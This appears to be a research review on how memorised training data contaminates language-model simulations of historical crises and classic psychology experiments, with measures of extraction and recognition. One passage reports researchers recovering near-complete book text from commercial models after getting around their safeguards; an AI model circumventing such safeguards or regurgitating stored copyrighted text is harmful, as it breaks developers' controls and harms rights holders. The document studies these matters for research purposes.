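# Memorised training data in language-model simulations of people and events, and how to keep it out

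## What memorisation means when a model is asked to play a part

Large language models are computer programs that produce text. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used them as stand-ins for people, a practice called simulation. A researcher describes a person, a group or a government to the model, sets out a situation, asks for a response, and treats the response as evidence about how real people would behave. A particular problem with simulation is that the model's training text may already contain the event or experiment being simulated, along with its result. Memorisation means that a model has stored particular training material and can reproduce it, word for word or in substance, when given a suitable prompt (the text a user gives it).

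Suppose a researcher gives a model the part of Austria-Hungary in the summer of 1914. The prompt describes the empire's army, its alliance with Germany, its quarrel with Serbia, and the shooting of the heir to the throne in Sarajevo by a Bosnian Serb nationalist. It also lists the moves open to the government, from sending a message to declaring war. Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, built a simulation of this kind, with one simulated player for each country. If the model replies by declaring war on Serbia, the researcher may record that it "chose war". The model may have worked out from the army, the alliance and the grievance what a government in that position would do, or it may have repeated what histories of the period report, that Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914.

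A good match with history can't show whether the model reasoned from the situation or repeated the historical record, because either would produce it. The difference matters because a researcher who weakens an alliance and reruns the crisis may learn something about how wars start if the model reasons from the situation, but not if it repeats the record. Telling the model to forget what came later doesn't help much. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) points out that a model may hold the outcomes of major events even when the prompt tells it to reason from an earlier moment.

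### How a language model produces text

Developers begin with a corpus, an immense collection of text, mostly from the internet. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the model predicts the next token of a passage (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the correct token more probable next time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of examples in the billions or trillions. The finished model has no copy of the corpus to consult, only the weights and whatever information from the corpus they retain.

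A model uses its weights to compute the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far, which *Heads or Tails* (2025) writes as $P(w_{l+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_l)$. A separate sampling function then picks one token using a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the text so far is "Austria-Hungary declared war on", and the model gives "Serbia" a probability of 0.90, "Russia" 0.06 and everything else 0.04 (the figures are invented). Laid end to end, these probabilities fill a line from 0 to 1. A random number of 0.35 falls in the stretch for "Serbia", and 0.93 falls in the stretch for "Russia". The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore end differently, which is how researchers get a hundred simulated "respondents" from one model.

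The model generates a quotation, a paraphrase of a textbook and a fresh inference by this same procedure, using the same weights to assign probabilities to the tokens. The output is not labelled as remembered or worked out.

After pre-training, a model can continue documents but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want and reward the answers that people prefer. A researcher can then tell the model to act as, for example, the government of Austria-Hungary. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes this as role-play, in which the model continues the text in a way that suits the character in the prompt, drawing on the novels, biographies, interviews and newspaper articles in its training data. The paper likens the model to an improvising performer, who settles on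 a character as the scene goes along, rather than to an actor with a script. When the character is famous, however, the training data already contains a record of what they said and did.

Most simulation prompts have three parts: a role, a situation and a question. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the common form, in which the researcher lists background traits such as age, gender and education, presents one condition of an experiment, and asks how this type of person would respond. Some researchers replace the list of traits with a longer file of one individual's past survey answers or interview transcripts, and call the result a digital twin. In a simulation of 1914, the role is the profile of the empire, the situation is the news from Sarajevo, and the question is the list of moves. Any of the three parts can refer to something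 in the training data.

### Four routes to the same declaration of war

Verbatim recall, the easiest kind of memorisation to define, is output that repeats a training text word for word or nearly so. An example would be a model that is asked for a note to Serbia and produces the sentences of the ultimatum Austria-Hungary delivered in Belgrade on 23 July 1914. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects the standard tests. In one, the tester gives the model the first part of a training text and checks whether it produces the rest exactly. A looser test counts the edits needed to turn the output into the original, divides by the length, and accepts any result below a chosen threshold as a match.

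Gist recall is output that repeats the content of training texts in new words. Here the model might send an ultimatum with a short deadline, receive a reply that concedes most of the demands, find this insufficient and declare war, without writing a sentence that a historian could trace to a source. An edit count would not detect this kind of recall. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) calls the underlying ability factual memorisation, in which the output matches a training text in meaning but not in wording. The terms "verbatim" and "gist" come from cognitive science, where they separate exact recall of surface detail from abstraction of meaning (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026, *Beyond Math*). Gist recall is probably the greater worry for simulations, if only because answers such as "declare war" are too short to be recognised as quotations.

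People want gist recall in other settings. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider memorising facts almost always desirable, and give the example of a user who asks why cats see well in the dark and reasonably expects the right answer. The same goes for a student who asks what Austria-Hungary did in July 1914, and gist recall becomes a fault only when someone mistakes the recalled answer for a prediction.

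Script knowledge, meaning general knowledge of what a kind of experiment is supposed to show, is harder to classify. A model can act it out even on new content. A prompt with two rival alliances, a murdered prince and a menu that includes "declare war" looks like a crisis game, and such games are usually meant to show how a crisis gets out of hand. A model could escalate for that reason alone. It would do the same with two invented kingdoms, because it would not need to recall any particular text about 1914.

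The fourth route, generalisation, is what makes simulation worth attempting. The corpus contains many accounts of governments, and of people generally, who felt humiliated, had a strong friend and faced a weaker opponent. A model may have learned from them some patterns in what tends to follow, and may apply these to a case it has not seen. These patterns also come from the training data. An objection to a simulation therefore has to show that one stored story, or the known point of the exercise, took the place of the general pattern. It is not enough to show that training shaped the answer, because training shapes every answer.

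Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give a simple reason why the output alone cannot show which of these happened: a model can add two numbers correctly without ever having seen that sum. They propose to measure memorisation by compression instead. The more probable a model makes a text, the fewer bits it takes to store the text with the model's help. They compare the model under study with a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the language and the world. What they call unintended memorisation of a text $x$ is the saving beyond what the reference model already provides, and their estimate comes down to

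$$\max\left(0,\ \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}\right).$$

If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 1 in 1,024 and the model under study gives it 1 in 4, the second model has memorised 8 bits of it. This measure works well for an obscure document but less well for the outbreak of the First World War, because a reference model trained on a broad range of text has learned from the same histories. The measure would then be near zero and the outcome of July 1914 would count as general knowledge, although a researcher who wants a model playing Austria-Hungary to decide without relying on the known outcome has good reason to call it memorised.

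A thought experiment distinguishes the four routes more clearly than their definitions do. If the prompt is changed so that Germany refuses its support in early July, a model that generalises should hesitate more, whereas one that recalls the gist would still produce the war. A model using script knowledge would quite possibly do the same, because the exercise still looks like one about escalation. If the researcher instead keeps the facts and replaces the names, recall becomes harder, but script knowledge and generalisation are unaffected. Real outputs probably mix these routes. For example, a model could recall the ultimatum from history books and work out its timing afresh.

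### Recognition, hallucination and bias

Recognition is a model's identification of the study, game or event behind a prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a set of standards for simulations with many interacting models, covers it under "unawareness", the requirement that simulated participants not know the hypothesis, the design or the criteria by which the researcher will judge them. Recognition is distinct from memorisation, although a model can only identify what left some trace in its training. A model that names the July Crisis when asked has shown only that it could draw on the material. Like a historian who plays Austria-Hungary in a seminar, it may recognise the crisis and still argue from the situation set out in the exercise. In principle, a model's answer may also follow the historical record even though the model fails to name the event when asked.

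Hallucination is the usual term for false statements in a model's output. If the simulated government announced that Serbia had accepted every demand, that would be a hallucination, because Serbia accepted most but not all of them. A memorised answer is often true, which makes it hard to notice. But a memorised answer can also be a hallucination when the stored material is out of date. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. It names France, the 2018 winner, as champion, which is false but matches the training text.

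Social bias learned in training is also distinct from memorisation. Hullman and colleagues list memorisation separately from systematic bias, in which they include answers that vary too little between simulated people and answers that caricature a group. Such a bias comes from patterns across many texts and is not tied to any single event. A model that portrays every Balkan government as reckless will do so both in a simulation of 1914 and in an invented dispute over fishing rights. Removing every trace of the real crisis from the prompt would not correct this bias.

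### Four experiments with people

Most simulations concern ordinary people, and researchers often begin with experiments whose human results they already know. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often refuse small shares, and first players commonly offer 40 to 50 per cent.

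Stanley Milgram's obedience study, at Yale University in the early 1960s, tested how far people would follow an order to hurt someone. An experimenter told each volunteer to give another man a stronger electric shock after every wrong answer. The shocks were fake, and the man was an accomplice. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the last switch, at 450 volts.

The naming game is about how a group arrives at a convention. Players meet in changing pairs, both name the same picture, and earn a reward if the names match. Neither sees what the rest of the group is doing. When partners mix freely, one name usually takes over without anyone arranging it.

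In his conformity study in the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a reference line, a question almost anyone gets right alone. The others in the room were working with Asch and gave the same wrong answer aloud first. The real participants went along with them on roughly a third of such trials. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) uses 37 per cent as the human baseline.

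Bose also sets out three explanations for a model that sides with the wrong majority in Asch's task. The model may be generally susceptible to social pressure, which would be generalisation from human conduct. It may have recognised the famous experiment and produced what a subject is supposed to do, which is recognition followed by script knowledge. Or it may be reproducing the response rates in the published accounts, which is gist recall. A single conforming answer is consistent with all three, but an experimenter can draw new lines, or replace the lines with another easy judgement, and see whether the model still conforms. This is harder to do with the crisis of July 1914, because a version with enough of its facts changed is a different crisis, and nobody knows how it would have ended.

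## Why a familiar question brings back stored material

A language model retains the July Crisis as a tendency, built up during training, to give certain words high probability after certain other words. Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "On 28 July 1914 Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia". When training reaches the last word, the model gives "Serbia" some probability $p$, and the training algorithm changes the weights to raise it. Under the usual training rule, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to $1-p$, so a word the model did not expect changes the weights much more than one it already expected. Training on later documents about other subjects adjusts the same weights and can partly undo the change, so a sentence that appears only once may leave little trace. The outbreak of the First World War appears in the corpus many times, and each appearance pushes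 the probabilities of the same words up again.

When a researcher later types a prompt, the model converts it into a long list of numbers and uses them to compute the next-token probabilities. Similar prompts tend to produce similar numbers and therefore similar predictions. If the prompt shares its names, dates and phrases with the histories, the words that followed in the histories become probable again. The model's own output then strengthens the effect. Once it has written "declared war on", the text looks more like the source, and the next word becomes even more probable.

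The probability of a whole continuation $s$ of $n$ tokens after a prompt $c$ is the product of the separate steps:

$$P(s \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(s_t \mid c, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}).$$

If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 at every step, it will get three tokens in a row right 73 per cent of the time, but fifty in a row only about 0.5 per cent of the time. It can therefore reproduce a long quotation reliably only if the probability is close to 1 at every step, while a short answer such as "declare war" can be reproduced with much lower probabilities.

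### A worked example

One can picture the consequence by treating the model's answer as a mixture. With weight $w$ the answer follows the recalled outcome, and with weight $1-w$ it follows general patterns of how governments behave:

$$P(\text{war}) = w R + (1-w)\,G.$$

$R$ is the chance that the model chooses war under recall, and $G$ is the chance under generalisation, when it uses general patterns alone. For illustration, suppose $R$ is 1, because the histories all end in war. Suppose also that $G$ is 0.3 if Germany supports Austria-Hungary and 0.1 if Germany refuses.

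| Prompt | $w$ | War rate, Germany supports | War rate, Germany refuses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two invented kingdoms | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Invented names, real sequence of events | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Real names, fresh wording | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Real names and dates, phrases from the histories | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.04 |

Changing the names and wording raises the war rate from 37 to 86 per cent, even though the armies, alliances and grievance stay the same. It also reduces the apparent effect of German support from 20 points under generalisation to 4 points.

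The table keeps $w$ fixed when Germany refuses, which is probably too simple. A refusal makes the prompt less like the histories, so $w$ might drop from 0.8 to 0.6. The war rate would then be $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.64$, and the apparent effect would be 22 points. That is slightly more than general patterns alone would give, so recall can exaggerate an effect as well as hide it.

A real model produces its probabilities in a single calculation, with no separate setting for $w$. A war rate of 86 per cent could therefore just as well come from $w = 0$ and $G = 0.86$. Only a comparison between prompts can provide evidence about $w$.

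### What counts as extractable

Researchers usually measure memorisation by trying to get the text back out. Much later work starts from the definition that Carlini, Lee and colleagues gave in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). A string $s$ is extractable from a model $f$ with $k$ tokens of context if $s$ directly follows a $k$-token passage $p$ somewhere in the training data, and $f$ produces $s$ under greedy decoding when given only $p$. Greedy decoding means taking the most probable token at every step. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context.

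A model can hold a text and still fail this test if the right continuation is very probable but another is slightly more so. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Under ordinary random sampling, Llama 1 13B would give the exact continuation of a passage about one time in seven, yet its greedy continuation differs from the book by a few tokens. If such near misses also count, the chance rises to at least 36 per cent. For OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, counting near misses raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent.

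The opposite error is also possible, because some text is easy to guess. Any competent model can continue a list of consecutive numbers. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore propose a definition with two conditions. The probability $p$ that the model generates the string must exceed a threshold, which the tester sets by running the same procedure on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. The string must also appear within a realistic number of attempts $n$, so that

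$$1 - (1-p)^n \geq 1 - \delta$$

for a small tolerance $\delta$, such as 0.05. The two conditions can come far apart. For Llama 3.1 70B and *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5 per cent of the book cleared the threshold for memorisation, but 100,000 attempts per passage would bring out only 12.3 per cent of it word for word. A model may hold much more than anyone can get it to recite.

### Size, repetition and the length of the cue

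Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, on roughly 500,000 passages from their training data. Each model received a passage without its last 50 tokens and had to produce those tokens exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised the success rate by 19 percentage points. To check that the larger models were not just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of them correctly, compared with 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

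The share also rose steadily with the number of copies of a passage in the corpus and with the length of the prompt. For the 6-billion-parameter model, it rose from 33 per cent with 50 tokens of context to 65 per cent with 450. These percentages come from a sample that deliberately over-represents repeated text, so they do not apply to the corpus as a whole. The trend still matters for simulation, because researchers who add authentic detail to make a scenario realistic may also be lengthening the cue.

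An observational study like this one has trouble separating repetition from other properties of the text, since a much-repeated sentence may also be a simple one. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by choosing at random how often each text appeared in the training data. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, inserting book passages, invented biographies and test questions 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The larger model needed fewer copies to memorise a text. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, where other material diluted them. Memorisation of texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training had weakened by the end, and texts from the last quarter were retained best.

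When the smaller corpus contained 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model filled in a missing detail almost perfectly if the prompt supplied most of the person's other details. It did much worse if the prompt gave only the name.

Repetition matters so much because a model can store only a limited amount. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings of bits, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them only by storing them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They mention a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 7 terabytes of text. If the same figure holds for that model, which is larger than any they tested, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or about one two-thousandth of its training text. On real text, their models memorised specifics until they reached capacity, then relied more on general patterns. A text that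 recurs throughout training is more likely to stay stored than one that appears once.

The copies need not be exact. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment that placed ten copies of an artificial passage in the training data and varied how many tokens differed between them. It measured how well a test could tell that the passage had been in the training data (membership inference), on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The test scored 0.90 with ten identical copies, 0.87 with four tokens changed, and still 0.68 with about a third of the tokens changed, compared with 0.59 for a single copy.

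Textbooks, lecture notes and encyclopedias describe famous events and experiments, such as Milgram's study, in overlapping phrases. A filter that deletes exact duplicates would leave most of these accounts in the training data, where they probably reinforce one another.

### Whole books and ordinary prompts

The largest measurements concern books, mainly because of copyright lawsuits. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens, and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent.

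Most models had memorised little of most books. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised perhaps 0.6 per cent of the passages in the collection from which the books came, but it had memorised nearly all of *1984*. Passages with at least a 1 per cent chance of exact reproduction covered 91 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, but only 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel. A model's average rate is therefore a poor guide to how much of a particular text it has memorised, and simulations tend to use famous texts.

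The study's controls included books from 2025, which appeared after Llama 3.1's training and yielded only copyright notices and popular quotations. Another control, Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce a few passages of one such book. These were quotations that circulate widely elsewhere, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Models seem to memorise famous text mainly because it is repeated more often in their training data. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books equally often, their models memorised both about equally well.

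Commercial products have safeguards against reciting books, but these do not remove the stored text. In experiments in August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026) recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. For Claude and GPT-4.1 they first had to get around the safeguards. These were the best results for each model, and the settings differed between models, so the figures are not a ranking of the products. Most experiments with other books recovered 10 per cent or less.

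All of these tests use the opening of the real text as a prompt, which few simulations do. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) also tested more ordinary prompts, using three models with public training data and searching the whole corpus for every stretch of text the models produced. When the prompts were everyday sentences, 0.4 to 0.9 per cent of outputs contained a copied stretch of at least 50 tokens. The figure rose to 1.4 to 2.8 per cent for new sentences close in content to the training data, and to 9.0 to 13.6 per cent for the actual openings of training documents.

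Closeness to the source thus increases copying even when the prompt quotes nothing, though copying remains uncommon. With no prompt at all, one of the models copied a long stretch in 41 per cent of its outputs, mostly computer code and coding exercises. The study did not cover prompts that mention a document's subject, title or author without quoting it, such as a prompt that sets a simulation in Vienna in July 1914.

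### Copied strings and recalled outcomes

Testers usually count a string as copied only if it is at least 50 tokens long, or roughly 37 English words. Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that a shorter match may be a common phrase, or the prompt may have given it away. Cooper and colleagues measured this risk in their work on the revised definition by comparing 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before OLMo 2 32B's training cutoff with 5,000 from after it. The model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54 per cent of the older passages and 1.84 per cent of the newer, unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was good guessing. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent.

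A recalled outcome such as "declare war" is too short for the test to count as a quotation. Lowering the minimum length would not help, because the phrase occurs in so many documents that the test would flag it every time, even when the model reached it by reasoning.

Longer answers may also share no wording with their source. Barmina and colleagues acknowledge that their search tool would miss a retelling in new words. A copy test that finds no match shows that the model did not quote, but the model may still have known the ending and used it.

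### Whether other words retrieve the same content

The best controlled evidence suggests that whether a prompt in new words can bring back stored material depends on what the model has stored. Wei and colleagues trained some of their models on many different paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies, and these models could answer new questions about the people. When the prompt gave only a name and the biography had appeared many times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies. Varied training text seems to have made the facts easier to retrieve with an unfamiliar prompt.

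With exam questions, however, a model trained on paraphrases of multiple-choice questions and their answers failed on the originals. In a test of common-sense reasoning, models did worse on items they had seen in a different format than on items they had never seen. Rewording may therefore prevent a model from recalling the answer to a puzzle, even though it does not prevent recall of a fact about a named person. The outcome of the July Crisis, or the finding of Milgram's study, looks more like a fact about a named thing, and it appears in the corpus in many versions. Models probably recall it as they do biographical facts, although Wei and colleagues did not test historical events or experiments of this sort.

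Some evidence also suggests that a description of content can bring back exact wording. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three commercial-scale models to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of books outside the fine-tuning data. They report that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books. The models also seem to retrieve text by meaning. When a model produced text from a different part of the book than the summary described, that part was 4.4 times as likely as chance to be among the tenth of passages most similar in meaning to the prompt.

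Cooper disputes the headline figure. The score counts any run of five words that matches the book, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt. The summaries are about half as long as the excerpts and often contain phrases from them. Liu and colleagues' breakdown supports the objection, since for books by authors outside the extra training, 77 per cent of the matched words lie in runs of five to nine words. They estimate chance matches by comparing each book with unrelated books, but that comparison would not detect phrases the model took from the book's own summary. Cooper accepts the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine. After suitable extra training, a model can therefore reproduce stored text when given a summary, but how much it reproduces is unsettled. Before that training, GPT-4o wrote passages that fitted the summaries and never copied more than 26 words in a row.

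A third line of work tests whether accuracy falls when benchmark questions are reworded. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that it did for two 7-billion-parameter models on school science questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) states the assumption behind these tests, that rewording would not lower the accuracy of a model that only reasoned. This is doubtful, because a paraphrase can make a question harder or simply less like the questions a small model handles well. Inferring reasoning from unchanged answers is even less reliable, because the model may have stored the fact well enough to retrieve it under any wording.

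### Verbatim and gist prompts

Jiang and Ferraro tried to influence models' recall by giving them instructions and by changing names. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 on scenes from television series, films and novels.

In the experiment with instructions, the models had to identify the speakers in a dialogue without speaker labels. A verbatim prompt told them to retrieve the names directly from memory without inferring anything. A gist prompt told them to work from relationships, events and personality traits, and not to retrieve who said the lines. Accuracy under the verbatim prompt was about the same as with no special instruction, and the gist prompt lowered it by around 10 per cent. Jiang and Ferraro conclude that the models rely on memory by default. This is plausible, but accuracy would also have stayed about the same if the models had largely ignored the verbatim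 instruction. Either way, the small fall under the gist prompt suggests that instructing a model not to remember has limited effect.

Changing the names had a much larger effect. The researchers took 200 excerpts of about 312 words each from 40 works and asked the models to name the source. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Names in the excerpt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
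|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 94 | 96 |
| Placeholders such as "P0" | 56 | 22 | 48 |
| Other names from the same culture | 56 | 52 | 58 |
| Names from a different culture | 40 | 24 | 32 |

Names are evidently a strong cue, but not the only one. When none of the names came from the story, the models still identified between a quarter and two fifths of the excerpts, presumably from the events, setting and turns of phrase.

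The researchers then compared results on six tasks with original and replaced names. GPT-4o's accuracy at guessing the speaker fell from 78.2 to 32.0 per cent. Its accuracy fell much less on questions about the plot of *Friends*, from 44.3 to 38.6 per cent, and on questions about a character's personality, from 56.0 to 52.0 per cent. Adding the gist instruction to the new names usually lowered scores a little further, but raised them in a few cases. Human readers' scores differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between the two sets of names, so the questions could still be answered with the new names.

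Jiang and Ferraro attribute the losses to blocked verbatim memory, but the experiment cannot quite show that. When a model no longer connects a speaker with Sheldon Cooper, it loses access to both the script and the gist of what it learned in training about how Sheldon behaves. The pattern across tasks fits either explanation, because guessing a speaker depends on knowing the character far more than answering a question about the scene does. For a simulation, the distinction matters less than the size of the effect, since replacing the names cut off a large amount of stored material of one kind or the other.

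### What instruction training changes

Most simulations use models that have been through instruction training, a part of post-training, and such models recite much less. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 405B, for which both versions are public, and measured a coverage score of 92.0 before instruction training and between 10.5 and 24.5 after it. Their extra training on novels raised the score to between 49.7 and 80.3. This coverage score is disputed, but they applied it to the same books at each stage, and the original model's longest copied stretch was 2,680 words.

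*Memorization* (2025), using a different measure, reports a similar pattern for the smaller Llama 3.1 70B. Extraction from the instruction-trained version was close to noise for every book. After further training on 500 or more examples, extraction rose noticeably for five books but did not improve for four others. The paper concludes that instruction training mainly changes how a model interacts with users and has little effect on what it has stored.

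Developers can also train models directly not to copy. *ParaPO* (2025) describes a method that finds passages a model has memorised, pairs each with a paraphrase, and trains the model to favour the paraphrase. Even if this training worked perfectly, the model could still restate anything in its training data in different words, and tests for copied wording would not detect it.

All three studies measured copied wording, so they don't show how instruction training affects the recall of outcomes. There is some reason to expect that it leaves this recall intact or even makes it easier. Developers reward models for correct answers to factual questions, and a correct answer about July 1914 is the recalled outcome in new words. When the prompt asks the model to speak as the government in Vienna, there is further reason to expect it to reword stored material. In the terms of the worked example,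 instruction training can nearly eliminate quotation without changing $w$.

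## Recognising an experiment and being steered by it

A model playing a subject in Asch's line test may recognise the experiment and still answer as it would have done otherwise. Asking the model to name the study tests only recognition. To test whether recognition affects the answer, a researcher has to change what the model recognises, keep the rest of the situation the same, and see whether the answer changes. Many researchers have asked models to name a study, but far fewer have run this comparison, which is hard to do without changing something else as well.

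### How often models can name the study

The largest count comes from the September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles*, which covers 576 simulation studies from 350 papers. The auditors took the instructions that each study gave its simulated participants and showed them to six models released in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model had to infer what the study simulated and what result the researchers expected. Three models then marked the answers. To pass, an answer had to name the phenomenon and correctly explain how it works. The six models passed in 65.2 per cent of cases.

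The rate varied widely by subject. It was 95.2 per cent for bargaining games, a group that includes the ultimatum game, and 8.3 per cent for simulations of how crowds move, though that group had only ten studies. An earlier pilot with 39 papers and older models, such as GPT-4o, gave an average of 50.8 per cent, and the auditors conclude that recognition grows as models become more capable. That is probably right, but the pilot and the later audit used different sets of studies, which may explain some of the rise.

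A model can sometimes pass this test without relying on memory. One of the audited studies, on the spread of fake news, told its agents (the simulated participants) to show confirmation bias, which means favouring information that fits what one already believes. Anyone who read that instruction could guess what the study was about. The test also asks the model to identify the study's aim, which simulated participants are never asked to do. The 65.2 per cent is therefore the share of cases in which a model can work out the aim when asked. The share in which it does so unprompted, during a simulation, could be much lower.

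### The social-balance rerun

To test whether recognition affects the results, the auditors repeated five of the studies with changed designs. The most relevant of the five concerns a theory that the psychologist Fritz Heider published in 1946. According to Heider, a group of three is balanced if all three are friends, or if two are friends and share an enemy. A later extension also counts three mutual enemies as balanced. If Anna likes both Ben and Carl, who hate each other, the group is unbalanced, and the theory predicts that someone's feelings will change. In 2024 Cisneros-Velarde reported that groups of language models can reach balance too.

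In that experiment, each agent received a prompt listing who liked whom and had to say whether its new opinion of another agent would be positive or negative. The auditors reran it with Llama 3 70B, ten times from each of the 64 possible patterns of liking and disliking among three agents. Balanced groups made up 60.7 per cent of the results, compared with 34.4 per cent in the redesigned version meant to hide the aim.

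The agents' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In the original version, they often cited Heider's theory when deciding how to treat the others. In the redesigned version, an agent with two friends who were enemies typically remarked that the situation was awkward and stayed friends with both. This reasoning is better evidence than the audit's recognition test because it comes from the same model during the same task. It is not conclusive, since a model can mention a theory that fits a choice it would have made anyway.

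But besides hiding the aim, the redesign made three other changes. First, the prompt no longer stated who liked whom, so agents had to infer this from a group conversation. An agent that has not inferred that Ben and Carl are enemies has no imbalance to resolve, whether or not it knows about Heider, and neither would a person. Second, the agents received names and personalities. Third, they described their feelings in their own words instead of choosing "positive" or "negative", and a program that scores the tone of a text classified each description as one or the other. Such a program could easily misclassify politeness as liking.

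The auditors tried to separate the effects of these changes with an ablation, a series of runs that adds or removes parts of a design. Real conversation between agents made almost no difference by itself. Personalities lowered the balanced share by 14 percentage points, and the measures against recognition lowered it by 26, which is also the whole gap between the original and the full redesign. If the auditors added each change on top of the last, as their phrase "incremental variants" suggests, the 26 points include the 14 from personalities, and the measures against recognition contributed only about 12. If they tested each change separately, the effects must overlap. In either case, the measures against recognition include withholding the facts about who likes whom, so the ablation cannot isolate the effect of knowing the theory.

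The paper also goes too far when it concludes that balance vanishes in the redesign. If one-sided feelings count as unbalanced, only 5 of the 64 starting patterns (about 8 per cent) are balanced. The groups end up balanced 34.4 per cent of the time, so they still move a long way towards balance, though perhaps only because models tend to give friendly responses and three mutual friends are a balanced group. A cleaner experiment would give every agent the full facts in both versions and vary only how closely the wording resembles Heider's.

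### The other four reruns

Two of the remaining reruns have little to do with recognition, because they removed instructions that a model could follow without having read any social science. When the auditors removed the order to show confirmation bias from the fake-news study, the share of agents that ended up believing the news fell from 56.1 to 32.8 per cent. In a version of the telephone game, where each agent passes a message to the next, the messages drifted from the original faster when the prompt no longer asked for accuracy.

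The rerun on herd behaviour has the same difficulty as the one on social balance. The original study gave a model the number of others who had chosen each answer to a question, and the redesign let the model find this out by talking to them. The odds of the model switching to the group's answer then fell by a factor of about 1.5. Hiding the tally makes both the experiment harder to recognise and the majority harder to see, so either could explain the drop.

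In the last rerun, newcomers to a social network chose whom to befriend. The original prompt listed how many friends each member already had, a cue to the well-known theory that popular members attract more newcomers. The redesign left these numbers out and had each newcomer chat with every member first. Both versions produced networks with a few very popular members. The auditors found no statistically detectable difference between the two, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

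The reruns also used older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B) than the recognition test, which used models from 2026. The auditors therefore measured recognition and behaviour mostly in different models.

### The naming-game dispute

In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported in *Science Advances* that groups of language models playing the naming game settle on a shared name without central direction. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) summarises the set-up. A program repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random, and each agent chooses one of ten names. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent sees its own last five rounds and an instruction to maximise its points. The prompt refers only to "Player 1" and "Player 2", not to a larger group.

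*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) disputes that this shows conventions emerging. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same observations. For example, a simulated July Crisis could end in war because the model reasoned its way to that outcome or because it recalled the history. Here the agents might be developing a convention through interaction, as people do, or they might have recognised the game and be reproducing what their training data contained about it. Barrie and Törnberg's argument depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

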